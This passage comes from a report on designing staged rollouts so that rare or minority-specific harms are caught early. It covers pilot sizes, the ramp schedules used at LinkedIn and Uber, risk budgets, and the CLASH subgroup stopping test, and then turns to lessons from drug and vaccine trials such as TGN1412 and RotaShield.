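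Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Prior-Free Sample Size Design for Test-and-Roll Experiments*, again take population size into account, but without the square-root formula's assumptions about how large the difference is likely to be. An experiment divides m people equally between two options, and the remaining N − m people then get the option that did better. They first choose m to minimise the largest possible total regret, which gives an experiment of only 230 people for a population of 10,000. When m is large, regret is greatest if one option always succeeds and the other always fails, because half the people in the experiment then suffer the full loss. A small experiment limits that loss, although such an extreme difference would be obvious after a few people.

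They therefore propose a different rule, under which the developer keeps adding pairs of people to the experiment as long as, for some possible difference between the options, another pair would spare later users more harm than it causes in the experiment. This rule puts about a third of the population in the experiment, which for a million people is about 333,000, half of them exposed to the new system. The experiment is so large because the harm another pair prevents and the harm it causes are both proportional to the difference between the options. The size of the difference therefore cancels out, and the developer would test a third of its users even when the choice hardly matters.

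The rule of thirds does not cover rare harms. Kawato and Sakaguchi show that if an outcome never occurs under one option and occurs about once in N people under the other, their rule requires an experiment with half the population. They call this case pathological and leave it out of the main result. That is sensible for a statistician comparing two advertisements, but this case matters most to a developer worried about serious injuries. The pilot formula's answer also approaches half the population as the harm becomes very rare.

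### Several stages instead of one

With a single pilot, the developer has to guess the harm rate in advance. Using several stages of increasing size makes the guess less important, because common harms appear in the small early stages and rarer ones in the larger later stages. Suppose again that there are a million users and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, and that harms take ten days to appear. The developer waits that long after each stage and withdraws the system if there has been any harm.

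| Total number of users at each stage | Stages | Expected harms | Days until everyone has a harmless system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 46,000, then everyone | 2 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 1,000, then ten times as many each time | 4 | 4.2 | 30 |
| 1,000, then twice as many each time | 11 | 1.4 | 100 |

The tenfold steps do slightly better than the best single pilot, and the developer doesn't need to know the harm rate to choose them. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the tenfold steps would cause 4.3 harms on average, while the pilot of 46,000 would cause 46. Doubling at each step causes even fewer harms but delays a harmless system by more than three months. If the developer learned of only a tenth of harms, doubling would cause about 14 harms and the tenfold steps about 42.

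So how fast to widen depends on whether the developer learns from more use or from more time. Economists have studied the same question for whole technologies. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption can be reversed.

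Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from harm than society does. They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is to limit how much the firm can scale up in each period, adjusting the limit as evidence arrives and leaving the firm free to go more slowly. This is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

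The result supports adjusting the pace to the evidence, but gives no numbers for a particular rollout. It also applies to technologies that nobody can withdraw, such as a model whose weights are public. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, so Gans's argument for speed is stronger in that case, provided that the harm appears quickly and is not permanent.

### LinkedIn's four phases

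A ramp schedule is the sequence of stage sizes and waiting times in a rollout. In 2015, LinkedIn's staff used more than 300 different schedules. A typical experiment went through four stages of about six days each, and staff spent nearly as long at 5 percent of users as at 50 percent. Xu and colleagues asked employees whether an experiment was more likely to produce a significant result with 5 percent of users for two weeks or with 10 percent for one week. Most chose two weeks at 5 percent, but one week at 10 percent is more likely to produce one, because an experiment gains little precision after the first week.

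Their SQR framework, named for speed, quality and risk, divides a rollout into four phases. In the first, the share of users with the new feature rises to 50 percent as quickly as the risk allows. It then stays at 50 percent for at least a week, so that the measurement includes weekends and occasional users. The third phase is an optional stop, for example at 75 percent, that lasts a day or less and checks whether the servers can handle the traffic. In the last phase, also optional, about 5 percent of users keep the old version for a month or more to show whether the effects last.

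In the first phase, an algorithm chooses among stages of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent. It measures the risk of each as

risk = size of the relative change in a metric × share of users the feature affects × share of users in the stage

Each metric has a limit on how much any experiment may change it in a day. Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent and a feature that affects everyone cuts messages sent by 2 percent. At 5 percent of users, the risk is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent, which is just acceptable, but a 10 percent stage would be too risky. The formula sets a minimum value for each of the two shares so that a terrible feature does not look safe because it reaches few people.

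The algorithm checks the risk every day with a generalised form of Wald's test and moves to the largest stage that passes. LinkedIn accepts up to a 20 percent chance of widening a feature that is too risky, but only a 1 percent chance of holding back one that is safe enough, because it has other systems for catching bad experiments quickly. If the test is inconclusive after seven days, the algorithm recommends widening.

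Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments through the algorithm. It recommended widening 58 percent of them after one day at 5 percent of users, and a full week of data would not have changed any of these decisions. In a replay of the whole first phase, 71 percent of the experiments reached 50 percent of users, with a median time of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. But every experiment in the sample had spent at least a week at 50 percent, so the replay did not include features that engineers had withdrawn earlier. The replay is therefore weak evidence of how well the algorithm catches the worst faults.

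The framework suits metrics that change within days and losses that a company can recover. Widening after a week of inconclusive results is dangerous when the harm is a rare injury. If a feature doubles a harm from 1 in 10,000 and the first stage has 10,000 users, the developer should expect one extra case. The results after a week will probably be inconclusive, and the rollout will go ahead. The formula also measures change relative to the group without the feature, so it cannot be calculated for a harm that never occurs in that group.

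### Schedules based on time, power and risk

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019), from the ride-hailing company Uber, compares three ways of deciding when to widen a rollout. All three run alongside a sequential test that can stop the rollout at any hour.

A time-based schedule sets the size and timing of each stage in advance. In one example, the feature goes to 1, 5, 20, 50 and then 100 percent of users on five successive days unless the test raises an alarm. Very large companies still use this kind of schedule. According to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), Meta first releases a change to a few machines or a small region and checks them for a set period, the "bake time", before expanding.

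A power-based schedule begins with the smallest change the developer wants to detect. After each stage, the algorithm calculates how many users the test needs to detect that change with, say, 80 percent power. If the data suggest a larger change, the test needs fewer users to confirm it, so the next stage is smaller. The developer can also cap the size of each stage.

A risk-based schedule limits the probable loss. The developer chooses a maximum loss C, such as 1,000 users who fail to book a trip because of the feature, and the probability of exceeding it that the company can tolerate. Write m for the current estimate of the average effect per user, which is negative if the feature does damage, and s for the standard deviation that expresses the uncertainty about it. With a tolerated probability of 10 percent, the largest total number of users is

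C / (1.28s − m)

and the next stage can add as many people as this allows. If the best estimate is no effect (m = 0) and s is one percentage point, the limit is 1,000/0.0128, or about 78,000 users. When more data have halved the uncertainty, the limit doubles to 156,000. If the estimate then worsens to a loss of one percentage point, it falls to about 61,000.

Zhao and colleagues tested the schedules on a week of real Uber data, to which they added an artificial fault that worsened a metric by 5 percent on average. They ran each schedule 200 times.

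| Schedule | Hours until detection | Observations until detection | Average loss | Runs that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow (5% on day two) | 58 | 11,126 | 135 | 12% |
| Time-based, fast (10% on day two) | 52 | 10,981 | 141 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 9,282 | 124 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 9,438 | 127 | 12% |

Every schedule caught the fault in at least 97 percent of runs. The risk-based schedule caught it soonest and kept the share of runs that exceeded the loss limit close to the intended 10 percent. It also released a harmless feature to everyone soonest, in 52 hours compared with 67 for the slow time-based schedule. But the slow schedule exceeded the loss limit just as rarely, and average losses were similar across all the schedules. Zhao and colleagues advise companies to start with a time-based schedule, which they consider safe enough for most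 business purposes, and to adopt one of the others if they lack statistical power or need tighter control of the risk.

These results come from a fault that was large, common and quick to appear. The metric measured an event that occurred in 70 percent of sessions, so the fault changed the outcome of about one session in 30. If a harm took ten days to appear, the five-day schedule would reach every user before the first case. A risk-based schedule could fail less obviously, because it would count users whose injuries have not yet appeared as unharmed. The algorithm would then underestimate the harm and speed up the rollout. A developer can avoid this by leaving users out of the calculation until enough time has passed for the harm to appear, but this slows the rollout.

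### A budget for the whole rollout

A risk budget is the total harm or loss that a rollout may cause before it must stop. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balance Risk and Reward*, designed an algorithm that widens a rollout as fast as such a budget allows. The cost of a stage is the difference between how its users fared with the new version and how they would have fared without it, added up over all of them. The developer sets a budget B and a small probability of exceeding it, such as 5 percent. For R, the total loss by the end of the rollout, the requirement is

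P(R ≥ B) ≤ 5%

We can't observe R directly, because we don't know how users of the new version would have fared with the old one. The algorithm therefore estimates R from a randomised comparison group, repeating the following steps at every stage.

1. Set aside part of the 5 percent for this stage. With ten equal stages, each gets about 0.51 percent.
2. Use the results so far to estimate the average outcome with and without the new version, and the uncertainty of each estimate.
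3. Estimate the loss so far, and predict the total loss after the next stage for each possible number of new users.
4. Choose the largest number for which the probability of exceeding the budget is within the stage's share, up to half the people available. If even one user would be too many, nobody gets the new version in this stage.

The calculation in step 4 reduces to a quadratic equation, which can be solved directly. A developer that expects to repair the feature during the rollout can reserve part of the budget for later stages.

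The simulations have ten stages of 500 people. With a budget of 500 units and almost no prior knowledge of the effect, the algorithm would give the new version to 13 people in the first stage. In the second stage, the new version could go to about 200 people if those 13 fared the same as the others on average, or about 140 if they lost an average of one unit each. The early groups are small mainly because the developer knows so little about the effect, and they grow quickly once there are any results.

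Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of several kinds of data, including yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. With a permitted risk of 5 percent, the rollouts exceeded the budget 1.2 to 1.5 percent of the time. A standard adaptive-trial algorithm with no budget widened too fast or too slowly, depending on how they tuned it. They also compared their method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated data for individual users. LinkedIn's data scientists had not set a budget, but their schedule roughly matched what Li's method would have chosen with a budget of 1,500 units, part held back for later stages.

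The method failed when the effect worsened over time. In this simulation, the new version did no damage in the first stage, one unit of damage per user in the second, two in the third and so on. The rollouts exceeded the budget 18.3 percent of the time, more than three times the permitted rate. The algorithm predicts each stage's damage from the average of earlier stages, so its predictions were always too low. In the third stage, 250 users losing two units each would use up the whole budget of 500 units.

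Harms that take time to appear could mislead the algorithm in the same way, because early results would look better than later ones even if the system never changed. The method also assumes that the version one user gets does not affect another user's outcome. If a chatbot helps a few users defraud other people, the comparison does not include the victims' losses.

A budget of this kind also lets gains for many people offset injuries to a few. Suppose every user of an assistant gains 0.2 units, and 1 in 10,000 suffers an injury that counts as a loss of 1,000 units. Injuries then cause an average loss of 0.1 units per user, so the assistant has a net gain and uses up none of its budget, however many people it injures at that rate. The method allows other definitions of what counts against the budget, so a developer could set a separate budget that counts only serious injuries.

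But the algorithm would then have to estimate the injury rate from very few cases. A first stage of 1,000 users would probably contain no injuries, in which case the estimated cost and its variance would both be zero. The algorithm could then go straight to half of the users, unless the developer had started with a cautious assumption about the injury rate. In a population of a million, about 50 of those 500,000 users would be injured.

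## Experiments in which only a minority is harmed

The ramp schedules and risk budgets in the last section rely mostly on averages over all users. If a new system harms a small group and doesn't affect anyone else, the average barely changes, and the rollout can pass every check while the harm continues.

Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated a trial of 2,000 people in which the treatment affected only 10 percent of participants. In the most harmful version, it worsened their outcomes by one standard deviation. The trial had one interim check, after 1,000 people, with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which requires stronger evidence to stop a trial early on. Even with harm that large, the test stopped the trial less than 20 percent of the time.

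### How averaging hides the harm

Write θ for the harm to each member of the group, s for the group's share of participants, σ for the standard deviation of the outcome and n for the number of people in each arm. The average harm is only sθ, because everyone outside the group contributes zero. In a test of the pooled data, the expected result, in standard errors, is

z = (sθ/σ) × √(n/2)

A test of the group alone has fewer people but an undiluted harm:

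z = (θ/σ) × √(sn/2)

At the interim check, with n = 500 and s = 0.1, the expected z is 1.6 in the pooled test, well below the threshold of 2.37, but 5 in a test of only the group's 100 members. The data already contain strong evidence of harm, but the pooled test will probably miss it. To have the same chance of detecting the harm as the group test, a pooled test needs a trial 1/s times as large, or ten times as large for a 10 percent group.

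If the treatment benefits the majority, a larger trial may not make harm to the minority any easier to detect. In another simulation by Adam and colleagues, the treatment improves outcomes by 0.1 standard deviations for 87.5 percent of people. A harm of 0.7 standard deviations to the other 12.5 percent would make the average effect exactly zero. A pooled test would then stop the trial no more often than its false alarm rate, however many people took part.

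A trial of surgery for emphysema, a lung disease, shows how an average can hide deaths among a minority of patients. *Patients at high risk of death after lung-volume-reduction surgery* (2001) reported on patients with very poor lung function and certain other warning signs, who made up about 13 percent of the 1,033 people randomised by then. Within 30 days of surgery, 16 percent of the 69 who had the operation died, compared with none of the 70 who received medical treatment. The trial stopped enrolling such patients and continued with others. When it ended, total mortality was 26 percent in both arms, according to NEJM Journal Watch (2003). In the pooled data, 7.9 percent of surgical patients and 1.3 percent of medical patients had died by 90 days, but this difference could not show which patients should avoid the operation.

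### How CLASH works

If investigators knew whom a treatment harmed, they could run the stopping test on those people alone. Usually they know only characteristics such as age, region or device type, and don't know which of these are linked to harm. Adam and colleagues designed CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously) for this situation. Investigators repeat its two steps at every interim check.

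The first step estimates the probability that the treatment harms each participant. A statistical model compares treated and untreated people with similar characteristics, and estimates the harm τ to each participant and the standard error e of that estimate. Adam and colleagues mostly use a causal forest, which combines many decision trees. The participant's weight is then

w = 1 − Φ((δ − τ)/e)

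Here δ is the smallest harm the investigators care about, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.2. A participant with an estimated harm of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with an estimated harm of zero gets 0.31. If more data reduce the standard error to 0.05, the second weight falls to 0.02.

The second step applies these weights to whichever stopping test the investigators prefer. For a simple comparison of averages, the result is

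z = [√W/(√2 σ)] × (weighted average with treatment − weighted average without)

where W is the total weight in each arm. People whom the treatment probably does not harm hardly count, so with enough data the test comes close to a test of the harmed group alone.

The first step needs cross-validation, which means estimating each participant's weight from other people's results. In Adam's simulations, the investigators split the participants into five parts and use four of them to calculate the weights for the fifth. Otherwise, treated people who did badly by chance would raise their own weights, and their bad luck would look like harm in the second step. The underlying problem is that anyone who compares enough groups will find some that seem to react differently, whether or not they do, as engineers at Snap described in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection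 for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018).

Adam and colleagues prove that, in large samples, CLASH almost never stops a trial that harms nobody. The proof does not cover small samples, but in their simulations CLASH raised no more false alarms than the pooled test. When the treatment harmed 12.5 percent of 4,000 participants, CLASH stopped the trial much more often than the pooled test did. For the largest harms, it did as well as an "oracle" test, which uses advance information about who is in the harmed group.

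### SUBTLE, the main rival

*Online Testing of Subgroup Treatment Effects Based on Value Difference* (Yu, Lu and Song, 2021) had already proposed a method called SUBTLE. It was built to find people who benefit from a new product, but investigators can reverse the outcome to look for harm. SUBTLE then compares a policy of giving the system only to people it seems to harm with a policy of giving it to nobody. If the system harms no one, the two policies produce the same number of bad outcomes. Data arrive in batches, and a model trained on earlier batches classifies who is harmed in the next one, which serves the same purpose as cross-validation. SUBTLE uses a form of Wald's test to track the difference in bad outcomes between the two policies.

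In Yu and colleagues' simulations with up to 2,300 people, SUBTLE had false alarm rates of at most 2.4 percent, below the 5 percent limit, and power above 80 percent for the strongest effects. But about 60 to 72 percent of the simulated population benefited, so the results are weak evidence that SUBTLE can find a small minority. In most of Adam's simulations with smaller groups, CLASH stopped harmful trials more often and sooner.

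### A software update in eight regions

Adam and colleagues also applied CLASH to a 2022 experiment in which a technology company gave a software update to about half of 500,000 participants. The outcome was a proprietary measure of bad user experience. In the full data, the update raised this measure by about 47 percent in Region 1, where roughly a sixth of participants lived. It raised the measure much less in Regions 2, 3 and 4, made no clear difference in Regions 5 and 6, and lowered it in Regions 7 and 8.

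With a check after every 20,000 participants, CLASH and an oracle that used only data from Region 1 both stopped the experiment at 40,000. The pooled test stopped it at 60,000 and SUBTLE at 80,000. Adam and colleagues suggest that SUBTLE was slow because the data were far from normally distributed.

These figures come from a single ordering of the participants. When Adam and colleagues shuffled the data 1,000 times, the advantage shrank:

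| Test | Original order | Average over 1,000 shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 40,000 | 48,500 |
| CLASH | 40,000 | 57,200 |
| Pooled test | 60,000 | 64,420 |

On average, CLASH therefore needed about 11 percent fewer participants than the pooled test, not a third fewer. The experiment was also a fairly easy case for the pooled test, because the update was harmful on average and did some harm in regions where about 60 percent of participants lived.

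CLASH correctly stopped the experiment, but the data at that point poorly identified who was at risk. After 40,000 participants, separate regressions showed a significant benefit in Region 4 and a significant harm in Region 6. The full data show a small harm in Region 4 and no clear effect in Region 6. The early estimate for Region 4 is more than five standard errors from the final one, too large a difference to attribute to chance. Perhaps the first participants differed from later ones, or the regressions understated the uncertainty.

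Adam and colleagues tested how much data CLASH needs by drawing smaller experiments from the same dataset. Region 1 was the harmed group, with 29 percent of participants, and each experiment had one check halfway through. CLASH clearly outperformed the pooled test only in experiments of 40,000 people or more, and came close to the oracle at about 90,000. In an experiment of 40,000, the halfway check includes about 5,800 people from Region 1. By comparison, a first rollout stage of 10,000 users includes 500 people from a minority that makes up 5 percent of users.

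Larger harms take less data to detect. In the simulations, CLASH still beat the pooled test with 400 participants, though with 200 neither was likely to stop the trial. But those harms were as large as one standard deviation, and rare harms are much smaller when measured this way. The faulty bill-paying assistant doubles missed payments from 10 to 20 per 1,000 users, a change of only 0.1 standard deviations. CLASH also performs worse when investigators record hundreds of characteristics, because there are more chance patterns for the model to find.

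### Later methods

No independent group appears to have tested CLASH on new data. The simulation code is public, but the software company's outcome measure is not. Later research has mostly produced alternatives to CLASH.

*GAAVI* (Cho, Dwivedi and Kallus, 2026) describes a test whose results investigators can check continuously once they have a minimum sample, which was 250 people in the simulations and 2,000 with real data. It tests whether the effect is zero for everyone, giving more weight to people for whom the estimated effect is large and precise. In samples of 10,000 from a French experiment with job-seekers, it detected differences that separate tests of eight groups missed because people within the same group had reacted in opposite ways. Testing sixteen groups worked better, but each group had fewer people, and each test needed stronger evidence because there were more tests. The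 paper does not compare its method with CLASH. A developer would need to investigate any alarm, since a benefit to one group can trigger it as easily as a harm.

If the developer already knows which groups to watch, separate tests are simpler. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) runs one sequential test per group on reports of harm and shows that correcting for the number of groups delays an alarm only modestly. With the always-valid tests described earlier, watching eight groups instead of one raises the threshold from 20 to 160 and lengthens the average wait for an alarm by about 70 percent.

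A method designed to protect groups can still fail to protect small ones. *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees each treatment a minimum share of the people in every group, but its limit on wrong conclusions weights each group by size. A design could therefore meet a 5 percent limit while always choosing the wrong treatment for a 5 percent minority, as long as it chose the right one for everybody else.

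### Exposing more of the minority

No test can make up for having too few people from the minority group. If the group is 5 percent of users, a stage of 10,000 users includes 500 of its members. The developer can oversample the group until it makes up half of the stage, which raises the number to 5,000 but also exposes ten times as many of its members to the risk.

The pilot model from the last section can show when this is worthwhile. Suppose a system will have a million users, 50,000 of them from the minority, and harms 1 in 1,000 minority users and nobody else. The developer withdraws it if any harm has occurred by the end of a stage.

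| Plan before full release | Minority members exposed | Chance of revealing the harm | Expected harms, including after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users, 5% from the minority | 500 | 39% | 30.5 |
| 10,000 users, half from the minority | 5,000 | 99% | 5.3 |
| 500 from the minority, then 4,500 more | 5,000 | 99% | 3.5 |
| 100,000 users, 5% from the minority | 5,000 | 99% | 5.3 |

Oversampling here prevents about 25 harms, all to members of the minority. The argument for it is that the group will face the risk anyway once the system reaches everyone, when far more of them will be using it.

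But suppose the system harms 1 in 1,000 people in every group. A stage of 10,000 people will then cause about ten harms and almost certainly reveal the fault, whatever its mix of groups. Oversampling raises the expected number of harms in the minority from 0.5 under ordinary sampling to five, and the developer learns nothing more about whether the system is safe. Oversampling is therefore easiest to justify when there is a specific reason to think the group faces a different risk.

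Research ethicists have a similar dispute about clinical trials. MacKay and Saylor, in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection*, argue that fairness in selecting participants combines four principles that can conflict: fair inclusion, fair burden sharing, fair opportunity and a fair distribution of risks to third parties. Oversampling a group serves fair inclusion by producing evidence about people whom studies might otherwise overlook, but it concentrates the burden on them. *Fair Subject Selection in Clinical and Social Scientific Research* gives priority to including "epistemically distinct groups", which supports oversampling a group if results from other people poorly predict how it will fare.

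The objection about burdens is stronger for a rollout than for a trial. Trial participants give consent, while users may not know that a developer chose them for an early stage because of their age or ethnicity. The group may also gain little from bearing this burden if the developer finds a fault that affects only that group and releases the system to everyone else without fixing it. Asking for volunteers from the group would answer part of this objection, though volunteers may differ from the rest of the group.

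Oversampling also distorts the overall average. If a 5 percent minority makes up half of a stage, estimates for all users should give each of its members a weight of 0.1 and everyone else a weight of 1.9. After this correction, the estimate from 10,000 people is only about as precise as one from a random sample of 5,500.

### Larger or longer stages

A developer can reach 5,000 minority members without oversampling by enlarging the stage to 100,000 users. Minority members are then no more likely than other users to be included, but 95,000 other people are exposed to any fault that also affects the majority. Adding minority members in two steps, as in the third row of the table, causes fewer harms than either large stage but takes longer.

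Another option is to keep the original 500 people in the stage for ten times as long. If the harm could happen to anyone on any day of use, this gives about as much evidence as 5,000 people would, but the same 500 bear all the risk. It helps much less if the harm depends on a fixed trait, such as an accent that a voice assistant misunderstands, because the 500 may not include anyone with that trait.

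Adding minority members to the comparison group exposes nobody to the new system and makes the estimate of the baseline rate more precise, but it cannot reveal a harm that has not yet occurred among the 500 users.

### Halting only for the group at risk

Once a test indicates harm to one group, the developer can withdraw the system from that group and continue with everybody else. Adam and colleagues consider this reasonable for milder harms, such as an app that starts slowly on some devices. For serious harms such as deaths, they suggest investigators may want to stop the experiment for everyone. If the harm is trivial compared with the benefit, as with headaches from a drug that cures cancer, investigators may continue the experiment unchanged.

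Some clinical trials are designed so that they can stop for one subgroup and continue for the others. *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) describes one that stops enrolling a subgroup once the data show which treatment is better for it. *Identifying Treatment Effect Heterogeneity with Bayesian Hierarchical Adjustable Random Partition* (2025) describes a design that also makes interim decisions separately for each subgroup, and allows stricter thresholds at first because early results vary so much by chance.

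To halt an experiment for one group, investigators need to know who belongs to it. CLASH gives a probability of harm for each person, so investigators still have to turn the high probabilities into a rule they can apply, for example by fitting a small decision tree. They can also identify the wrong group. In the software experiment, a developer that followed the regional regressions at 40,000 participants would have withdrawn the update from Region 6, where it did no clear harm, and kept it in Region 4, where it did some.

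Halting an update for one group also leaves that group under-represented in the data, so later results need correcting. When Adam and colleagues simulated halting the update only in Region 1, the estimated average harm over all regions fell to 0.03, compared with 0.11 when every region continued. Giving the data from Region 1 more weight raised the estimate to 0.10.

If a developer withholds a system from the group it harms, people in that group lose whatever benefits the system has until the developer repairs it. If the group is a region or a type of phone, this may be a minor inconvenience. If the group is defined by race, sex or disability, withholding a useful service could itself be unlawful discrimination, and the developer may do better to pause the whole rollout while engineers look for the fault.

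## What drug and vaccine trials have learned about rare harms

Medicine has released new products in stages much longer than the software industry has. In phase 1, a new drug usually goes to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, in small groups that receive rising doses. Phase 2 tests it in a few hundred patients, and phase 3 in several hundred to several thousand, usually with a randomised comparison group. Once regulators approve the drug, doctors may prescribe it to millions of people, while the manufacturer and health authorities watch for harms that the trials missed. In this section, an exposure means one person receiving the drug or vaccine, or one dose where the risk differs from dose to dose.

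### Six volunteers in one morning

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. Animal studies had shown no toxic effects. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo, in infusions ten minutes apart. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions. Within 16 hours, all six men given the drug were critically ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, two after prolonged intensive organ support.

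The trial cautiously planned four groups of eight, with doses rising from 0.1 to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and at least 14 days of observation between groups. But within the first group, the sixth man received TGN1412 only an hour after the first, so nearly everyone had the drug before anyone felt ill. In the earlier formula for expected harms, 1/d + r × p × L, the harm was certain (p = 1) and unmistakable (d = 1), the staff treated about six people an hour (r), and the first symptoms took about an hour to appear (L). The formula gives seven harms, more than the number of men who received the drug. If the staff had treated one volunteer a day, it would give just over one.

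The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) concluded that treating six people at almost the same time was unnecessary for assessing safety. It recommended a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to emerge before the next person's dose. One option is to treat volunteers in pairs, one with the drug and one with a placebo, and wait between pairs. Six pairs require five waits, compared with 11 for 12 people treated singly in random order. The report also recommended that trial plans state when laboratory results would come back, as well as when staff would take samples. The TGN1412 samples went to an off-site laboratory, and the results were not available while the emergency developed.

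A UK expert group also recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and then waiting, according to *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

The trial also shows that a significance test can add little when a harm is this obvious. All six treated men reacted and neither of the two men on placebo did, which gives a one-sided p value of 0.036 with Fisher's exact test. That p value alone is only modest evidence, yet nobody doubted that the drug was responsible, because healthy people on a placebo almost never react like this and all six men fell ill so soon after the infusion.

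Treating people one at a time works well for harms that appear within hours or days. If a harm took a month to appear, treating six people this way would take at least five months, and six people would still be too few to reveal a harm that affects one person in 1,000.

### What 1,500 patients can reveal

In the 1990s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should receive a drug before approval if it is meant to be taken for more than six months for a condition that is not life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) calls for about 1,500 people in total, including short-term users. Usually 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months, and 100 for at least a year. The table shows what regulators can learn from groups of these sizes about a harm that occurs only with the drug and appears within the treatment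 period.

| Patients | Highest plausible rate if none is harmed | Chance of seeing a harm of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of seeing a harm of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one year) | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 (six months) | 1% | 26% | 3% |
| 600 (six months) | 0.5% | 45% | 6% |
| 1,500 (any duration) | 0.2% | 78% | 14% |

The guideline's 3 percent figure for the one-year group is the rule of three applied to 100 people. Trials that follow it are expected to describe harms that affect about 1 percent of patients within three months, but not those that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000. A harm that takes longer to appear can be much more common than 1 in 1,000 and still go unnoticed. If a drug injures one patient in 100 after nine months of use, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 long-term patients is affected.

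These numbers rest partly on the observation that most side effects first appear within a few months. The guideline calls for more patients when there is reason to expect a late or rare harm, such as a warning from animal studies or a similar drug. It also calls for more when the benefit is small or when healthy people will take the drug to prevent disease. Vaccines are given to healthy people, and their trials are often larger, typically with 5,000 to 10,000 participants.

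### RotaShield

Each year in the 1990s, severe diarrhoea caused by rotavirus put about 50,000 young children in US hospitals and killed an estimated 600,000 worldwide. The United States licensed its first rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, on 31 August 1998. A few cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, had already occurred in its trials. Almost all children recover with prompt treatment, but some need surgery.

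According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a page by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 27 trials of several related vaccines had recorded five cases of intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 on placebo. The rate was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but even if the vaccines were harmless, at least five of six cases would occur in that group 39 percent of the time by chance. All six would occur there 10 percent of the time, so six cases were too few to show a statistically significant increase. Only about 7,000 of the infants had received RotaShield itself. Investigators later estimated its excess risk at about 1 in 10,000, which would mean fewer than one extra case among those infants on average.

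The few cases were still useful because they led the manufacturer to list intussusception as a possible side effect and health authorities to ask doctors to report it to VAERS, a national system for suspected vaccine injuries. By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports. The CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated that infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June and that 14 to 16 of them would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by coincidence. VAERS had reports of only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated by then, which was no more than expected. Investigators were still worried because many cases were probably missing from VAERS and because 12 of the 15 reported infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

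Two early studies also suggested harm but were too small to establish it. At Kaiser Permanente, a health plan in Northern California, 9,802 infants had received the vaccine. Their rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but the 95 percent interval was 0.7 to 50. Preliminary data from Minnesota showed a similar rate in the first week.

The CDC called the evidence inconclusive but recommended on 16 July that doctors postpone further vaccinations. A pause did little harm at that point, since the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then. In effect, the agency required less evidence to pause the vaccine than to prove the harm.

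Larger studies then confirmed the risk. A comparison of 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not found the risk was 37 times as high three to seven days after the first dose. A study of 463,277 children in health plans found it was 30 times as high. The CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* gives a range of one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose, so RotaShield had probably caused between 45 and 100 cases. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

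By the end of that year, VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, up from 15 in early July. Few of the additional infants can have fallen ill after the warning. The publicity probably showed doctors what to look for and prompted them to report older cases, which sharply raised the fraction of cases recorded.

Withdrawing the vaccine also left children unprotected against rotavirus. The United States had about four million births a year, so an excess of 1 in 10,000 would mean 400 additional bowel obstructions, far fewer than the 50,000 children hospitalized with rotavirus. The CDC's advisers gave weight to the belief that fluids given by mouth could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus. That belief was less relevant in places where many children died for lack of treatment. The United States did not have another rotavirus vaccine until 2006.

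### Trials built around one harm

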